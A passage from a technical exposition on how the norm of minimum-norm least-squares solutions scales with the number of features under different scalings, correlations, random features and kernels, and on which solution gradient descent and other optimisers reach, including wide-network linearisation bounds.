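This tends to ‖y‖² as p grows, so the norm approaches a constant. More generally, if the coefficients have standard deviation p^(−a), the norm scales as p^(a − 1/2), which grows with p when a > 1/2.

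*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the second convention for random features, which are many fixed, randomly chosen functions of the same input. The model multiplies the weighted sum of the features by 1/√p. Beyond the threshold, both the signal part and the noise part of the squared norm are proportional to p/(p − n), which is 2 at p = 2n, 1.11 at p = 10n and 1.01 at p = 100n. The norm is therefore almost constant for large p, whereas under the variance-1 convention it would fall steadily for the same model.

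Both conventions give identical predictions, because the weights grow by the same factor as the features shrink. This holds only when all features change by the same factor. Unequal factors lead to a different solution, as in the earlier example where one unknown had larger units. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the general case, in which minimising θᵀMθ, for a positive definite matrix M, is the same as minimising ordinary length after multiplying each row by M^(−1/2). *Keeping greed good* (2012) warns that, in either case, solutions of equal norm under different scalings are not directly comparable.

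The typical size of a prediction on a new input does not depend on the features' units. For features with mean zero and covariance Σ, the mean squared prediction is θ̂ᵀΣθ̂. In an isotropic design, this is ‖θ̂‖² when the features have variance 1 and ‖θ̂‖²/p when they have variance 1/p. In both cases it falls like 1/p. With 100 labels of typical size 1 and 10,000 independent features, the model fits the training labels exactly, but its predictions on new inputs are typically only about 0.1 in size. They are small because θ̂ is a combination of the training rows, and a new row is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

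### Labels that carry a signal

So far the length of y has not depended on p. It does when y = Xθ* + ε, and the minimum-norm solution is then X⁺Xθ* + X⁺ε. Its squared length is the sum of a signal term, a noise term and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of X.

The signal term is the squared length of the projection of θ* onto the row space. For Gaussian coefficients, this n-dimensional space is equally likely to have any orientation. If we project the p unit coordinate vectors onto it, their squared lengths add up to n, the trace of the projection matrix. By symmetry each has mean n/p, and so does any other fixed unit vector. The signal term therefore has mean (n/p)‖θ*‖². By the chi-squared law, the noise term has mean σ²n/(p − n − 1). Together,

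E‖θ̂‖² = (n/p)‖θ*‖² + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

For n = 100, ‖θ*‖² = 1 and σ² = 1, this is 1.51 at p = 200, 0.211 at p = 1,000 and 0.0201 at p = 10,000. Hastie and colleagues prove that a limit of the same form holds for any independent coefficients with slightly more than four finite moments, when the average is taken only over the noise. *C-Learner* (2024) states the corresponding limit for the squared norm itself.

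Only the noise term becomes very large near the threshold. The signal labels Xθ* are small in exactly the directions where X has small singular values, so dividing by those values does not make the signal term large. The noise is about equally large in every direction, and dividing it by a small singular value magnifies it.

With ‖θ*‖ fixed, both terms fall like 1/p, but the signal term stays constant if each new column adds the same amount of signal. For example, if every true weight equals b, then ‖θ*‖² = pb² and the signal term is nb² for every p. The noise term still falls toward zero, so the norm levels off at b√n. The rule ‖θ̂‖ ≈ ‖y‖/√p still holds, but ‖y‖ now grows like √p. With b = 0.1, the variance of the signal in each label rises from 10 at 1,000 columns to 100 at 10,000.

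The exponent can also lie between 0 and −1/2. If the squared true weights fall off as j^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, then ‖θ*‖² grows like p^(1 − a) and the solution's norm shrinks like p^(−a/2), for example p^(−1/4) when a = 1/2. If a is greater than 1, the total signal is finite and the exponent is −1/2 as usual.

Someone who adds features to an existing data set is in yet another position, because the labels are already there and do not grow. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the labels depend on more features than the regression uses. If the features are independent Gaussians, the unused ones act as extra noise. Let r² be the total squared size of the true weights, of which the first p columns carry q. Then

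E‖θ̂‖² = (n/p)q + n(σ² + r² − q)/(p − n − 1).

New columns with signal move some of r² from the second term to the first, but the total stays the same, and the norm falls like 1/√p. The exponent depends on whether new columns make the labels larger, not on whether they carry signal.

### Copied columns

The norm can also shrink when nothing about the model's predictions changes. Take any system Xθ = y and repeat every column k times, which gives kp unknowns. The new coefficient matrix Xₖ satisfies XₖXₖᵀ = kXXᵀ, so the formula for the minimum-norm solution gives each copy of a column 1/k of the original weight. The squared norm is now

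k × ‖θ̂‖²/k² = ‖θ̂‖²/k,

and the norm is smaller by a factor of √k. A new input has its features repeated in the same way, and k copies with 1/k of the weight each contribute what the single feature did before. Every prediction is the same.

In the earlier example, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9, replacing each column with four copies changes the solution from (1, 2, 2) to four copies of (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) and reduces its length from 3 to 1.5. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* describes the same equal split among identical predictors in ridge regression. With a positive penalty λ, though, copying changes the predictions slightly, because spreading the weights over k copies reduces the effective penalty to λ/k.

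The table compares copying with adding fresh features, for 100 equations with ‖y‖² = 100, Gaussian features and y independent of X.

| Features | Columns | Mean of ‖θ̂‖² | Typical size of a new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent, variance 1 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| The same 200, each repeated 50 times | 10,000 | 0.0202 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 independent, variance 1 | 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.10 |
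| 10,000 independent, variance 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 101 | 0.10 |

Going from 200 to 10,000 independent features reduces the mean squared norm a hundredfold, while copying features alone reduces it fiftyfold. The solutions in the second and third rows differ by only a factor of two in squared norm, but their predictions differ in size by a factor of ten. The solutions in the last two rows make identical predictions, although their squared norms differ by a factor of 10,000.

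Researchers often use the norm of the weights to measure a model's complexity because they consider it more informative than the number of parameters. These examples show that the norm can measure complexity only for a fixed set of features in fixed units. Within such a set, a smaller norm does restrict the predictions, since |xᵀθ| is at most ‖x‖‖θ‖. Between models of different widths, a fall in the norm may reflect only repeated features or a change of scale. Wang and colleagues, who study test error as a function of the norm, explicitly do not claim that it is the best measure of capacity.

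The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure when columns are copied. Repeating 50 columns 200 times gives 10,000 unknowns, but the matrix still has rank 50, so 100 equations cannot be solved for arbitrary right-hand sides.

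## What if the features are correlated or built from the same inputs?

Copied columns are an extreme case of correlation. Most features are not copies, but many overlap. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, for example, and random features of one input are all functions of the same numbers. The covariance matrix Σ records this overlap. Its eigenvectors are p perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues v₁, …, vₚ are the variances along those directions. Rotating the axes to match these directions preserves lengths, so correlated features pose the same problem as uncorrelated features with unequal variances. The norm depends on how the total variance, Tr Σ = v₁ + … + vₚ, is spread over the directions.

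### Why weak directions act like a ridge penalty

Suppose that a few directions have large variance and a great many have small variance. Each data point then has a strong part and a weak part, and the equations read

Xₛθₛ + X_wθ_w = y,

where s marks the strong directions and w the weak ones. The weak parts of two data points are nearly perpendicular because they have so many coordinates, and each has squared length close to the total weak variance T. The perpendicular calculation from the previous section therefore applies to them. If the strong weights leave a residual r = y − Xₛθₛ, the shortest weak weights that fit it have squared length about ‖r‖²/T.

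The minimum-norm solution makes the total squared length as small as possible, so its strong weights approximately minimise

‖θₛ‖² + ‖y − Xₛθₛ‖²/T.

Multiplying by T gives the ridge objective for the strong features alone, with penalty T. The strong part of the full solution therefore behaves like a ridge fit, which leaves errors at the data points. The weak directions fit each point's error separately, so the full solution matches every label exactly. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, calls this effect self-induced regularisation.

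### The effective ridge

The same idea works without a sharp line between strong and weak directions. In an isotropic design, projecting the true weights onto the row space keeps an average share n/p of every direction. With unequal variances, the share is larger where the variance is larger, and in large systems it approaches

vⱼ/(vⱼ + λₙ)

for direction j, with one number λₙ for all directions. The row space has n dimensions, so the shares must add up to n:

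Tr(Σ(Σ + λₙI)⁻¹) = n.

This equation determines λₙ, the effective ridge. If all variances are positive, the left-hand side falls from p towards zero as λ rises from zero, so there is exactly one positive solution when p > n and none when p < n. In the second case, ordinary least squares has no built-in ridge. The name fits because ridge regression on the whole population, which minimises E(y − xᵀθ)² + λₙ‖θ‖², multiplies the true weight in direction j by the same share.

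For example, with 100 data points, ten directions of variance 9 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.01, the equation gives λₙ ≈ 1.09. The minimum-norm solution captures about 89% of each strong direction and 0.9% of each weak one. The strong directions take up 8.9 of the row space's 100 dimensions, and the weak ones take up the other 91.1. The rougher argument above gives nearly the same ridge penalty, 1 per data point, because the total weak variance is T = 100.

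Bach proves the limit when n and p grow in proportion, the variances stay between two positive bounds, and the data points' coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent with light tails. An explicit ridge penalty adds to the built-in one. In Wang and colleagues' equation for a penalty λ, n − λ/λ* replaces n on the right-hand side, where λ* is the combined effective ridge.

### The norm under a general covariance

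For the minimum-norm solution, Wang and colleagues find that the squared norm, averaged over the noise, approaches

θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + λₙI)⁻¹θ* + σ²/λₙ.

The first term is the signal part. The squared length of θ* projected onto the row space is θ*ᵀX⁺Xθ*, so each squared true weight counts in proportion to the share of its direction that the row space captures.

The noise part follows from an argument like the proof of the chi-squared law. It equals σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and the i-th diagonal entry of that matrix is 1/‖h‖², where h is the part of data point i perpendicular to all the other data points. The average squared length of h is the variance that the other data points leave uncovered. They cover a share vⱼ/(vⱼ + λₙ) of direction j, so the uncovered variance is

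Σⱼ vⱼ × λₙ/(vⱼ + λₙ) = λₙ × n.

Each of the n diagonal entries is therefore about 1/(nλₙ), and their sum is 1/λₙ.

For Σ = I, the equation for the effective ridge becomes p/(1 + λₙ) = n, so λₙ = p/n − 1. The noise part is then σ²n/(p − n), and the signal part is (n/p)‖θ*‖². These match the exact Gaussian formulas except for the 1 in p − n − 1, which is negligible in large systems. The formulas also give the correct result for the copied columns. Repeating 200 independent features 50 times gives 200 directions with variance 50 and zero variance in the rest. With n = 100, the effective ridge rises from 1 to 50, and the noise part falls by a factor of 50.

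If y is independent of X, as in the chi-squared law, the squared norm is about ‖y‖²/(nλₙ), with nλₙ in place of p − n.

Wang and colleagues tested the norm formulas for ridge regression on 1,000 Gaussian features, varying the number of data points. The k-th feature had variance 1/k and true weight k^(−3/2), and the noise variance was 0.0004. The simulated norms agreed with the predicted curves. For a positive penalty, they also prove a finite-size bound on the relative error in each part of the norm. With high probability, this error is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

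### Correlated features of equal variance

Bach gives an upper bound on the effective ridge,

λₙ ≤ (Tr Σ/n)(1 − n/p),

with equality when all directions have the same variance. If every feature has variance 1, then Tr Σ = p whatever the correlations, and the bound is p/n − 1, the isotropic value. Correlation can therefore only increase the noise part of the norm.

Correlation can increase the noise part without changing its exponent. Suppose every pair of features has correlation ρ. One shared direction then has variance 1 + (p − 1)ρ, and the other p − 1 directions have variance 1 − ρ. The shared direction uses up about one of the n dimensions of the row space, and the rest behave like an isotropic design with smaller variance. The effective ridge is about (1 − ρ)(p − n)/(n − 1). With n = 100, p = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the noise part is 0.220σ², compared with 0.111σ² for uncorrelated features,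 but it still falls like 1/p as p grows.

### When each new direction is weaker than the last

The exponent changes if added features bring less and less variance. In a standard model, the k-th direction has variance k^(−α), and α = 0 is the isotropic case. The number of equations n stays fixed while the number of features p grows.

For α between 0 and 1, the total variance grows without limit, approximately as p^(1 − α)/(1 − α). The rows still become nearly perpendicular, with squared lengths close to this total. The effective ridge is therefore about Tr Σ/n, and the noise part of the squared norm is about

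σ²n(1 − α)/p^(1 − α).

The corresponding length falls like p^(−(1 − α)/2). For α = 1/2, using ten times as many features shortens it by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 3.2 in the isotropic case. The signal part falls at the same rate if the true signal contributes bounded variance to the labels.

At α = 1 the total variance grows only like the logarithm of p, and so the noise part eventually falls like 1/log p. Above α = 1 the total variance is finite. The inner products between the rows then converge, because the later features add almost nothing to them, and the norm levels off at a positive value. Wang and colleagues approximate the sum in the effective-ridge equation by an integral, which gives

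λₙ ≈ (C/n)^α, with C = π/(α sin(π/α)).

The noise part therefore levels off near σ²(n/C)^α. For α = 2, C is π/2, so 100 data points give a limit of about 4,100σ².

The table shows the noise part for 100 equations and σ² = 1, from numerical solutions of the effective-ridge equation.

| Features p | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 1.92 | 27.8 | 4,460 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.515 | 15.5 | 4,130 |
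| 100,000 | 0.00100 | 0.159 | 11.0 | 4,100 |

At α = 2, going from 1,000 to 100,000 features reduces the squared norm by only 8%. The hundredth direction has a standard deviation of just 0.01 and later directions are weaker still, so using them to fit noise takes large weights. How much such a fit harms predictions is a separate question that depends on how many weak directions the noise is spread across.

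Variances that shrink towards zero fall outside the assumptions of Bach's theorems, but Bach found that the formulas matched simulations in this case too.

### Random features and their kernel

In the power-law model, each new column is weaker than the last. When features are computed from the same inputs, the thousandth often varies as much as the first but largely repeats what earlier features contain. Random features are the standard example. Each has the form φ(x, w), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, x is the input and w is a random vector drawn once for that feature.

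In the convention that divides each feature by √p, the inner product between the feature vectors of inputs x and x′ is an average,

(1/p) × Σⱼ φ(x, wⱼ)φ(x′, wⱼ).

As p grows, this average converges to its mean over w, which is a kernel k(x, x′). *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (2026) defines a kernel, in the real-valued case, as a symmetric function of two inputs whose matrix of values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues.

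Every kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm on that space. For a combination f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared kernel norm is aᵀKa, where K is the n by n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) on the training inputs. The kernel interpolator is the function of smallest kernel norm that fits all the labels. If K is invertible, its coefficients are a = K⁻¹y, as *Adaptive Subspace Modeling With Functional Tucker Decomposition* (2026) proves by the same perpendicularity argument that identified θ̂. Its squared norm is therefore

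yᵀK⁻¹y.

The interpolator's squared kernel norm is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is the formula ‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y with K in place of XXᵀ. For scaled random features, XXᵀ converges to K as the number of features grows, so the norm of the minimum-norm weights converges to the kernel norm of the interpolator.

The chi-squared law also shows how the norm approaches this limit. Hold the training inputs fixed. Before scaling, each column of the feature matrix lists the values of one random feature on the n inputs, and different columns are independent. If these columns were Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K, the feature matrix would be K^(1/2)G, where G has independent standard Gaussian entries. The system K^(1/2)Gθ = y has the same solutions as

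Gθ = K^(−1/2)y,

and the squared length of its right-hand side is yᵀK⁻¹y. The law from the Gaussian case then gives

‖θ̂‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y/χ²ₖ, with k = p − n + 1 degrees of freedom.

This version holds even for labels that carry a signal, because the random vectors w are independent of the labels. The mean squared length of the unscaled weights is yᵀK⁻¹y/(p − n − 1), so their length falls like 1/√p. For scaled features, the mean squared length is p/(p − n − 1) times the squared kernel norm.

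Replacing real random features, which are not Gaussian, with Gaussian ones often gives accurate results. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives its formulas for Gaussian features, applies them to features that set negative values to zero (ReLU features), and finds strong empirical support for the substitution. The same kind of effective ridge appears in that paper as a single number acting on the full feature space.

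Wang and colleagues also average over the training inputs. For scaled random features beyond the threshold, their formula for the squared norm is

(p/(p − n)) × [θ*ᵀ(Λ + λₙI)⁻¹θ* + σ²/λₙ].

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix of the kernel's eigenvalues, and λₙ solves the effective-ridge equation with Λ in place of Σ. The vector θ* now holds the coefficients of the true function in the kernel's eigenfunctions. These eigenfunctions have mean square 1, so the signal part lacks the factor Σ that appears in the linear formula. The expression inside the square brackets does not depend on p.

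Their simulation used 100 data points, noise variance 0.01, eigenvalues k^(−3/2) and true coefficients k^(−11/10), with Gaussian vectors in place of the eigenfunctions. The simulated norms scattered around the predicted curve. For these values, the bracket is about 10.8, including 2.7 from noise, so the predicted squared norm of the scaled weights is about 21.6 at p = 200 and 12.0 at p = 1,000, and levels off at 10.8. Without the scaling, the squared norm is 0.108 at p = 200, 0.012 at p = 1,000 and 0.0011 at p = 10,000.

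The proofs are less complete here than for linear features. Wang and colleagues proved a finite-size error bound for the noise part at a positive penalty, but the matching bound for the signal part remains open.

The norm still falls as the inverse square root of p − n, but the constant in front can be much larger than for independent features. For a kernel with eigenvalues k^(−2), rescaled so that the features have variance 1 on average, fitting pure noise at 100 points gives a squared norm of about 6,700σ²/(p − n), compared with 100σ²/(p − n) for independent features. Reaching the same norm takes about 67 times as many features beyond the threshold. Kernels whose eigenvalues fall quickly produce smooth functions, and a smooth function needs large weights to fit noise that jumps from one data point to the next.

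### Random projections

Bach's analysis of random projections leads to the same norm by a different calculation. The data are n points in d dimensions, with d larger than n, and they form the rows of a matrix X. Multiplying X by a random d by m matrix S, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, gives m new features. The fitted model uses the shortest η that solves XSη = y, so its weights on the original features are Sη.

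If S is Gaussian, the new features are exactly Gaussian for fixed X, with kernel matrix XXᵀ. The squared norm of η is then yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by a chi-squared variable with m − n + 1 degrees of freedom. Bach works with prediction error instead of the norm and allows other light-tailed entries in S. For labels without noise, the part of the error that comes from using finitely many projections is

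yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y/(m − n) × (variance of the data outside the row space of X).

The first factor is the squared norm of η. It appears because Sη also has a random component in directions that the training data do not constrain, and the size of this component is proportional to ‖η‖. The second factor is close to nλₙ, the uncovered variance from the derivation above. Label noise adds σ²/λₙ to yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y on average, so it contributes σ²n/(m − n) to this part of the error, as in Bach's theorem.

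As m grows, the norm of η falls like 1/√m, but the weights Sη converge to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm solution on the original features, so their length does not go to zero. Bach points out that one can compute this limit directly, without solving a problem with many projections.

In one set of experiments, Bach used 200 data points in 400 dimensions and up to 800 projections. The underlying entries of both the data and S were random signs, and the variances were either equal or proportional to 1/k. The measured errors, averaged over 40 repetitions, closely matched the formulas in both cases.

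### Waves on a circle

Features of a single input can also do slightly better than independent ones. In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) take inputs from D equally spaced points on a circle. The features are waves of D different frequencies, scaled so that every coefficient is a complex number of size 1/√D. The training set contains about n of the points, and the model uses about p of the frequencies. These two random selections are the only randomness in the coefficient matrix.

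The true function combines all D waves, with random weights whose expected total squared size is 1, and the noise on all D points has total expected squared size σ². For p > n, Xu and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the fitted and true weights approaches

1 − 2n/D + (1 + σ²)(n/D)(D − n)/(p − n).

Expanding the squared distance identifies each term. The 1 is the squared length of the true weights, 2n/D is twice their inner product with the fitted weights, and the last term is the squared norm of the fitted weights. Since the n labels have total squared size of about (1 + σ²)n/D,

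‖θ̂‖² ≈ ‖y‖²(D − n)/(p − n).

Independent Gaussian coefficients with the same variance, 1/D, would give a squared norm of ‖y‖²D/(p − n). Using waves instead multiplies this by 1 − n/D, a 10% reduction for 100 points out of 1,000. The norm is smaller because the rows of the full table of waves are exactly perpendicular, whereas Gaussian rows are only nearly so. When the model uses all D frequencies, its rows don't overlap at all and the solution has the same length as y.

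## Which solution does training reach, and how far do the weights move?

Machine-learning programs usually start from some weights θ₀, often random, and improve them in many small steps rather than computing the minimum-norm solution from its formula. An underdetermined system has infinitely many solutions, so the one a program reaches depends on the kind of step it takes. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at the solution nearest to θ₀.

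### Why gradient descent ends at the nearest solution

The squared error ½‖Xθ − y‖² has gradient Xᵀ(Xθ − y). With step size η, gradient descent repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηXᵀ(Xθₜ − y).

The gradient is Xᵀ times a list of n numbers, so it is a combination of the rows of X. Every step therefore lies in the row space, and the null-space part of the weights never changes.

Multiplying the update by X and subtracting y gives a rule for the residual rₜ = Xθₜ − y:

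rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηXXᵀ)rₜ.

Along the i-th eigenvector of XXᵀ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηsᵢ², where sᵢ is the matching singular value of X. If the rows are independent and η is below 2/s_max², all these factors lie between −1 and 1, and the residual shrinks geometrically to zero. The weights then solve the system. Every solution has the row-space part θ̂, and this one has also kept the null-space part of θ₀, so the end point is

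θ_∞ = θ̂ + Pθ₀,

where P is the projection onto the null space. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at θ̂ itself. From any other start, the total change θ_∞ − θ₀ still lies in the row space, so it is the shortest change that leads to a solution, and no other solution is as close to θ₀.

The change is itself the minimum-norm solution of Xδ = y − Xθ₀, so it corrects the errors of the starting weights and does nothing else:

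θ_∞ − θ₀ = X⁺(y − Xθ₀).

The scaling laws for ‖θ̂‖ therefore also apply to the distance travelled, with the initial error in place of y. Oymak (2019), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Optimization with Applications to Neural Nets*, gives this distance as the length of θ̂, which is right when the starting predictions Xθ₀ are zero but not in general. For the equation x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9, the start (1, −1, −4) predicts −9 and is off by 18. Gradient descent adds (2, 4, 4) and ends at (3, 3, 0), a distance of 6 from the start, while θ̂ = (1, 2, 2) has length 3.

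The number of steps training needs depends on the singular values of the coefficient matrix. With 100 equations, 10,000 unknowns and Gaussian coefficients of variance 1/p, the singular values lie roughly between 0.9 and 1.1, so each step with η = 1 shrinks the residual by roughly 80% or more. Correlated features can make training far slower because they can produce small singular values. Along a direction with singular value 0.01, the same step size removes only 0.01% of the residual per step.

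### Methods that end somewhere else

The proof requires only that every step lies in the row space and that the error goes to zero. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so its steps also stay in the row space. Stochastic gradient descent uses one data point or a small batch at a time. Its steps stay in the row space too, because the gradient for one data point is a multiple of its row. Both methods reach the nearest solution if they converge to an exact fit. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out in *Deep learning* (2021) that the same holds for any procedure that fits the data without leaving the span of the rows.

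Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, does leave the row space. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and rescaling coordinates separately generally takes a vector out of that space. In the small example, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2, 2). Adam's division cancels the factors of 2, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator, so all three unknowns move by the same amount. Starting from zero, Adam moves towards (1.8, 1.8, 1.8), which has length 3.12. This solution is longer than θ̂, but its largest entry is smaller than that of any other solution.

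Adam ends at the shortest solution when length is measured by the largest entry. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) describes the general pattern. Following only the signs of the gradient is steepest descent in the largest-entry norm. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats the weights as matrices, is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. With many equations, such a method may not end exactly at the solution that is smallest in its own norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) reports that even changing a setting such as the step size can change which solution the method reaches.

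The solution that training reaches also depends on how the model encodes its weights. Suppose that θᵢ = uᵢ² and that gradient descent trains the uᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for uᵢ contains a factor 2uᵢ, so large weights grow faster than small ones. With very small steps, the logarithms of the θᵢ, rather than the θᵢ themselves, move within the row space. If every uᵢ starts at 0.01, training in the example ends near (0.015, 2.25, 2.25). These entries add up to about 4.51, and the smallest possible sum for a non-negative solution is 4.5. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin review a theorem for the general case: if the end points converge as the start shrinks to zero, and their limit fits the data, then that limit minimises the sum of the entries over all non-negative solutions.

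Lecture notes titled *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describe these cases in a common framework, mirror descent. Each step of ordinary gradient descent minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the squared Euclidean distance from the current weights. Mirror descent measures distance differently in the penalty, which changes the solution that counts as nearest.

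With a different loss, the weights may never converge. Classifiers often use the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. If a linear rule can separate the two classes, the weights under gradient descent grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest θ for which yᵢxᵢᵀθ ≥ 1 at every data point, with labels yᵢ = ±1. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* reports that earlier work found a similar result for Adam, with the size of θ measured by its largest absolute entry instead of its length. The distances below are for squared error, where training converges.

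### How far the weights travel

To compare the distance with the size of the starting weights, take a model with p independent features of variance 1 and divide its output by √p, so that the entries of X have variance 1/p. The starting weights are independent standard Gaussians, so θ₀ has length about √p. The starting prediction at each data point is then a random number with variance about 1. If the labels also have variance 1 and are independent of the starting predictions, the initial errors have variance 2, and

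‖y − Xθ₀‖ ≈ √(2n).

The rows of X have length about 1, so when p is much larger than n, the shortest correction is about as long as the vector of errors. The weights therefore move a distance of about √(2n). Relative to the start, they move by about

√(2n/p).

For Gaussian features and labels independent of X, the mean squared distance has an exact formula. The correction is X⁺y − X⁺Xθ₀. The first part is the minimum-norm solution for y, with mean squared length np/(p − n − 1). The second is the projection of θ₀ onto an n-dimensional space, with mean squared length n. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

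E‖θ_∞ − θ₀‖² = n + np/(p − n − 1).

The table gives the square root of this mean for 100 data points, and its ratio to √p.

| Weights p | Distance moved | Relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.4 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 14.2 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 0.014 |

The distance hardly changes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 weights, but the starting vector gets longer, so the relative move falls. Each weight starts with a typical size of 1, so the last column is also the typical change in a single weight. If the features instead have variance 1 and the starting weights have variance 1/p, the starting vector has length about 1 and the distance falls like 1/√p. The relative move is the same because both conventions describe the same model.

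About half of the squared distance the weights move comes from cancelling the model's random starting predictions. If the model instead starts with zero output on the training data, the relative move drops to about √(n/p), or 0.10 for 10,000 weights and 100 data points. If n grows in proportion to p, the relative move does not shrink as the model gets larger. With random starting predictions and 100 weights per data point, it stays at about 0.14.

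### Wide networks and their linear approximation

The output f(x; θ) of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. Close to the starting weights, though, it is nearly linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) lists the p derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is the linearised network. Its features are these derivatives, one for each weight. They form an n by p matrix J, the Jacobian, which takes the place of X. Gradient descent on the linearised network therefore changes the weights by the shortest Δ that solves

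JΔ = y − f(θ₀),

with f(θ₀) the list of starting predictions. The matrix JJᵀ is the network's neural tangent kernel, often shortened to NTK.

The approximation holds only if the weights stay close to the start, and a short calculation shows when they do. Consider a network with m hidden neurons,

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) × Σᵣ aᵣσ(wᵣᵀx),

where the output weights aᵣ are fixed at +1 or −1 and training changes only the vectors wᵣ. Suppose that the inputs have length 1 and that the second derivative of σ is at most 1 in size. If wᵣ changes by Δᵣ, the linear approximation for that neuron is off by at most ‖Δᵣ‖²/(2√m). Adding up the neurons gives a total error of at most

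‖Δ‖²/(2√m).

If the distance ‖Δ‖ stays bounded as the network widens, as it did in the linear model, this error goes to zero, even though the output changes by as much as the labels require. For ‖Δ‖² = 200, the bound on the error is 1 with 10,000 neurons and 0.1 with a million. In a wide enough network, the linear approximation is therefore accurate over the short distance it predicts the weights will move.

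This argument is circular, because real training follows the network and not its approximation. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, avoid the circularity by assuming that the singular values of the Jacobian stay between two positive numbers α and β near the start. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, each unit of distance then lowers the training error ‖f(θ) − y‖ by at least α. No path can lower it by more than β per unit. If the initial error is E, the gradient flow path therefore has length at most E/α, and every solution is at least E/β away. So gradient flow travels at most β/α times the distance to the nearest solution.

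For ordinary gradient descent, their theorem has an extra factor of 4, which smaller steps remove. The bounds on the singular values must hold within a distance 4E/α of the start. Within that distance, the Jacobian must also either change by at most α²/(2β) or change at a bounded rate while training takes smaller steps. In the linear example with 10,000 weights, α ≈ 0.9, β ≈ 1.1 and E ≈ 14.1, so the distance must be between 12.9 and 15.7. When features are strongly correlated, β/α can be in the hundreds, and the guarantee that training ends near the closest solution is then weak. The pair also prove that stochastic gradient descent stays within a similar neighbourhood with high probability.

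Their result for networks with one hidden layer requires a strictly increasing σ and at least as many input dimensions as data points. It holds for any number of hidden neurons, but the requirement on input dimensions rules out most large data sets, and they acknowledge a huge gap between the theorem and practice.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, obtain a bound for every single neuron. Their network has the form above with the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(z, 0). With high probability, each neuron's weight vector stays within

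4√n × ‖y − f(θ₀)‖/(λ₀√m)

of its start, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide network's kernel matrix. The initial error is of order √n, so the bound is of order n/(λ₀√m). It falls like 1/√m because each neuron's output enters the sum with a factor 1/√m, and its gradient has the same factor. All m neurons together can still change the output by an amount of order 1, since each contributes a change of order 1/√m times 1/√m.

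ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the proof bounds the change in the Jacobian by counting sign changes. A neuron's derivative changes for an input x only if wᵣᵀx changes sign. If no weight vector wᵣ moves further than 0.01, the sign can change only for neurons where wᵣᵀx started within 0.01 of zero. About 0.8% of neurons start that close, so the kernel barely changes during training.

The result assumes that all inputs have length 1, no two are parallel, the labels are bounded and the starting weights are Gaussian. The number of neurons must be at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. With n = 1,000 data points, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, far more neurons than any computer can train. In a small 2018 experiment with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, the largest distance that any neuron moved fell as the network widened. This suggests that the effect begins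 at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) note that individual neurons in a deep network may not all stay close to their initial weights. They instead bound the average distance the weights move in each layer, for smooth functions σ. The width they require grows like n⁴ and, in a plain network, exponentially with the number of layers. The exponential growth does not occur in a residual network, where each layer adds a small correction to the output of the one before.

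A later theorem by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin requires less width. For two-layer networks with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, a smooth σ and the usual 1/√m scaling, training behaves as it does in the linearised network once the number of weights, md, is well above n². Their bound on the difference between the two networks' predictions on new inputs vanishes only when m is far above n⁵/d⁴, though they do not expect this condition to be tight. Fitting the training data requires only md ≥ n, so many overparameterised networks fall outside these guarantees.

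### The tangent space as a set of lottery tickets

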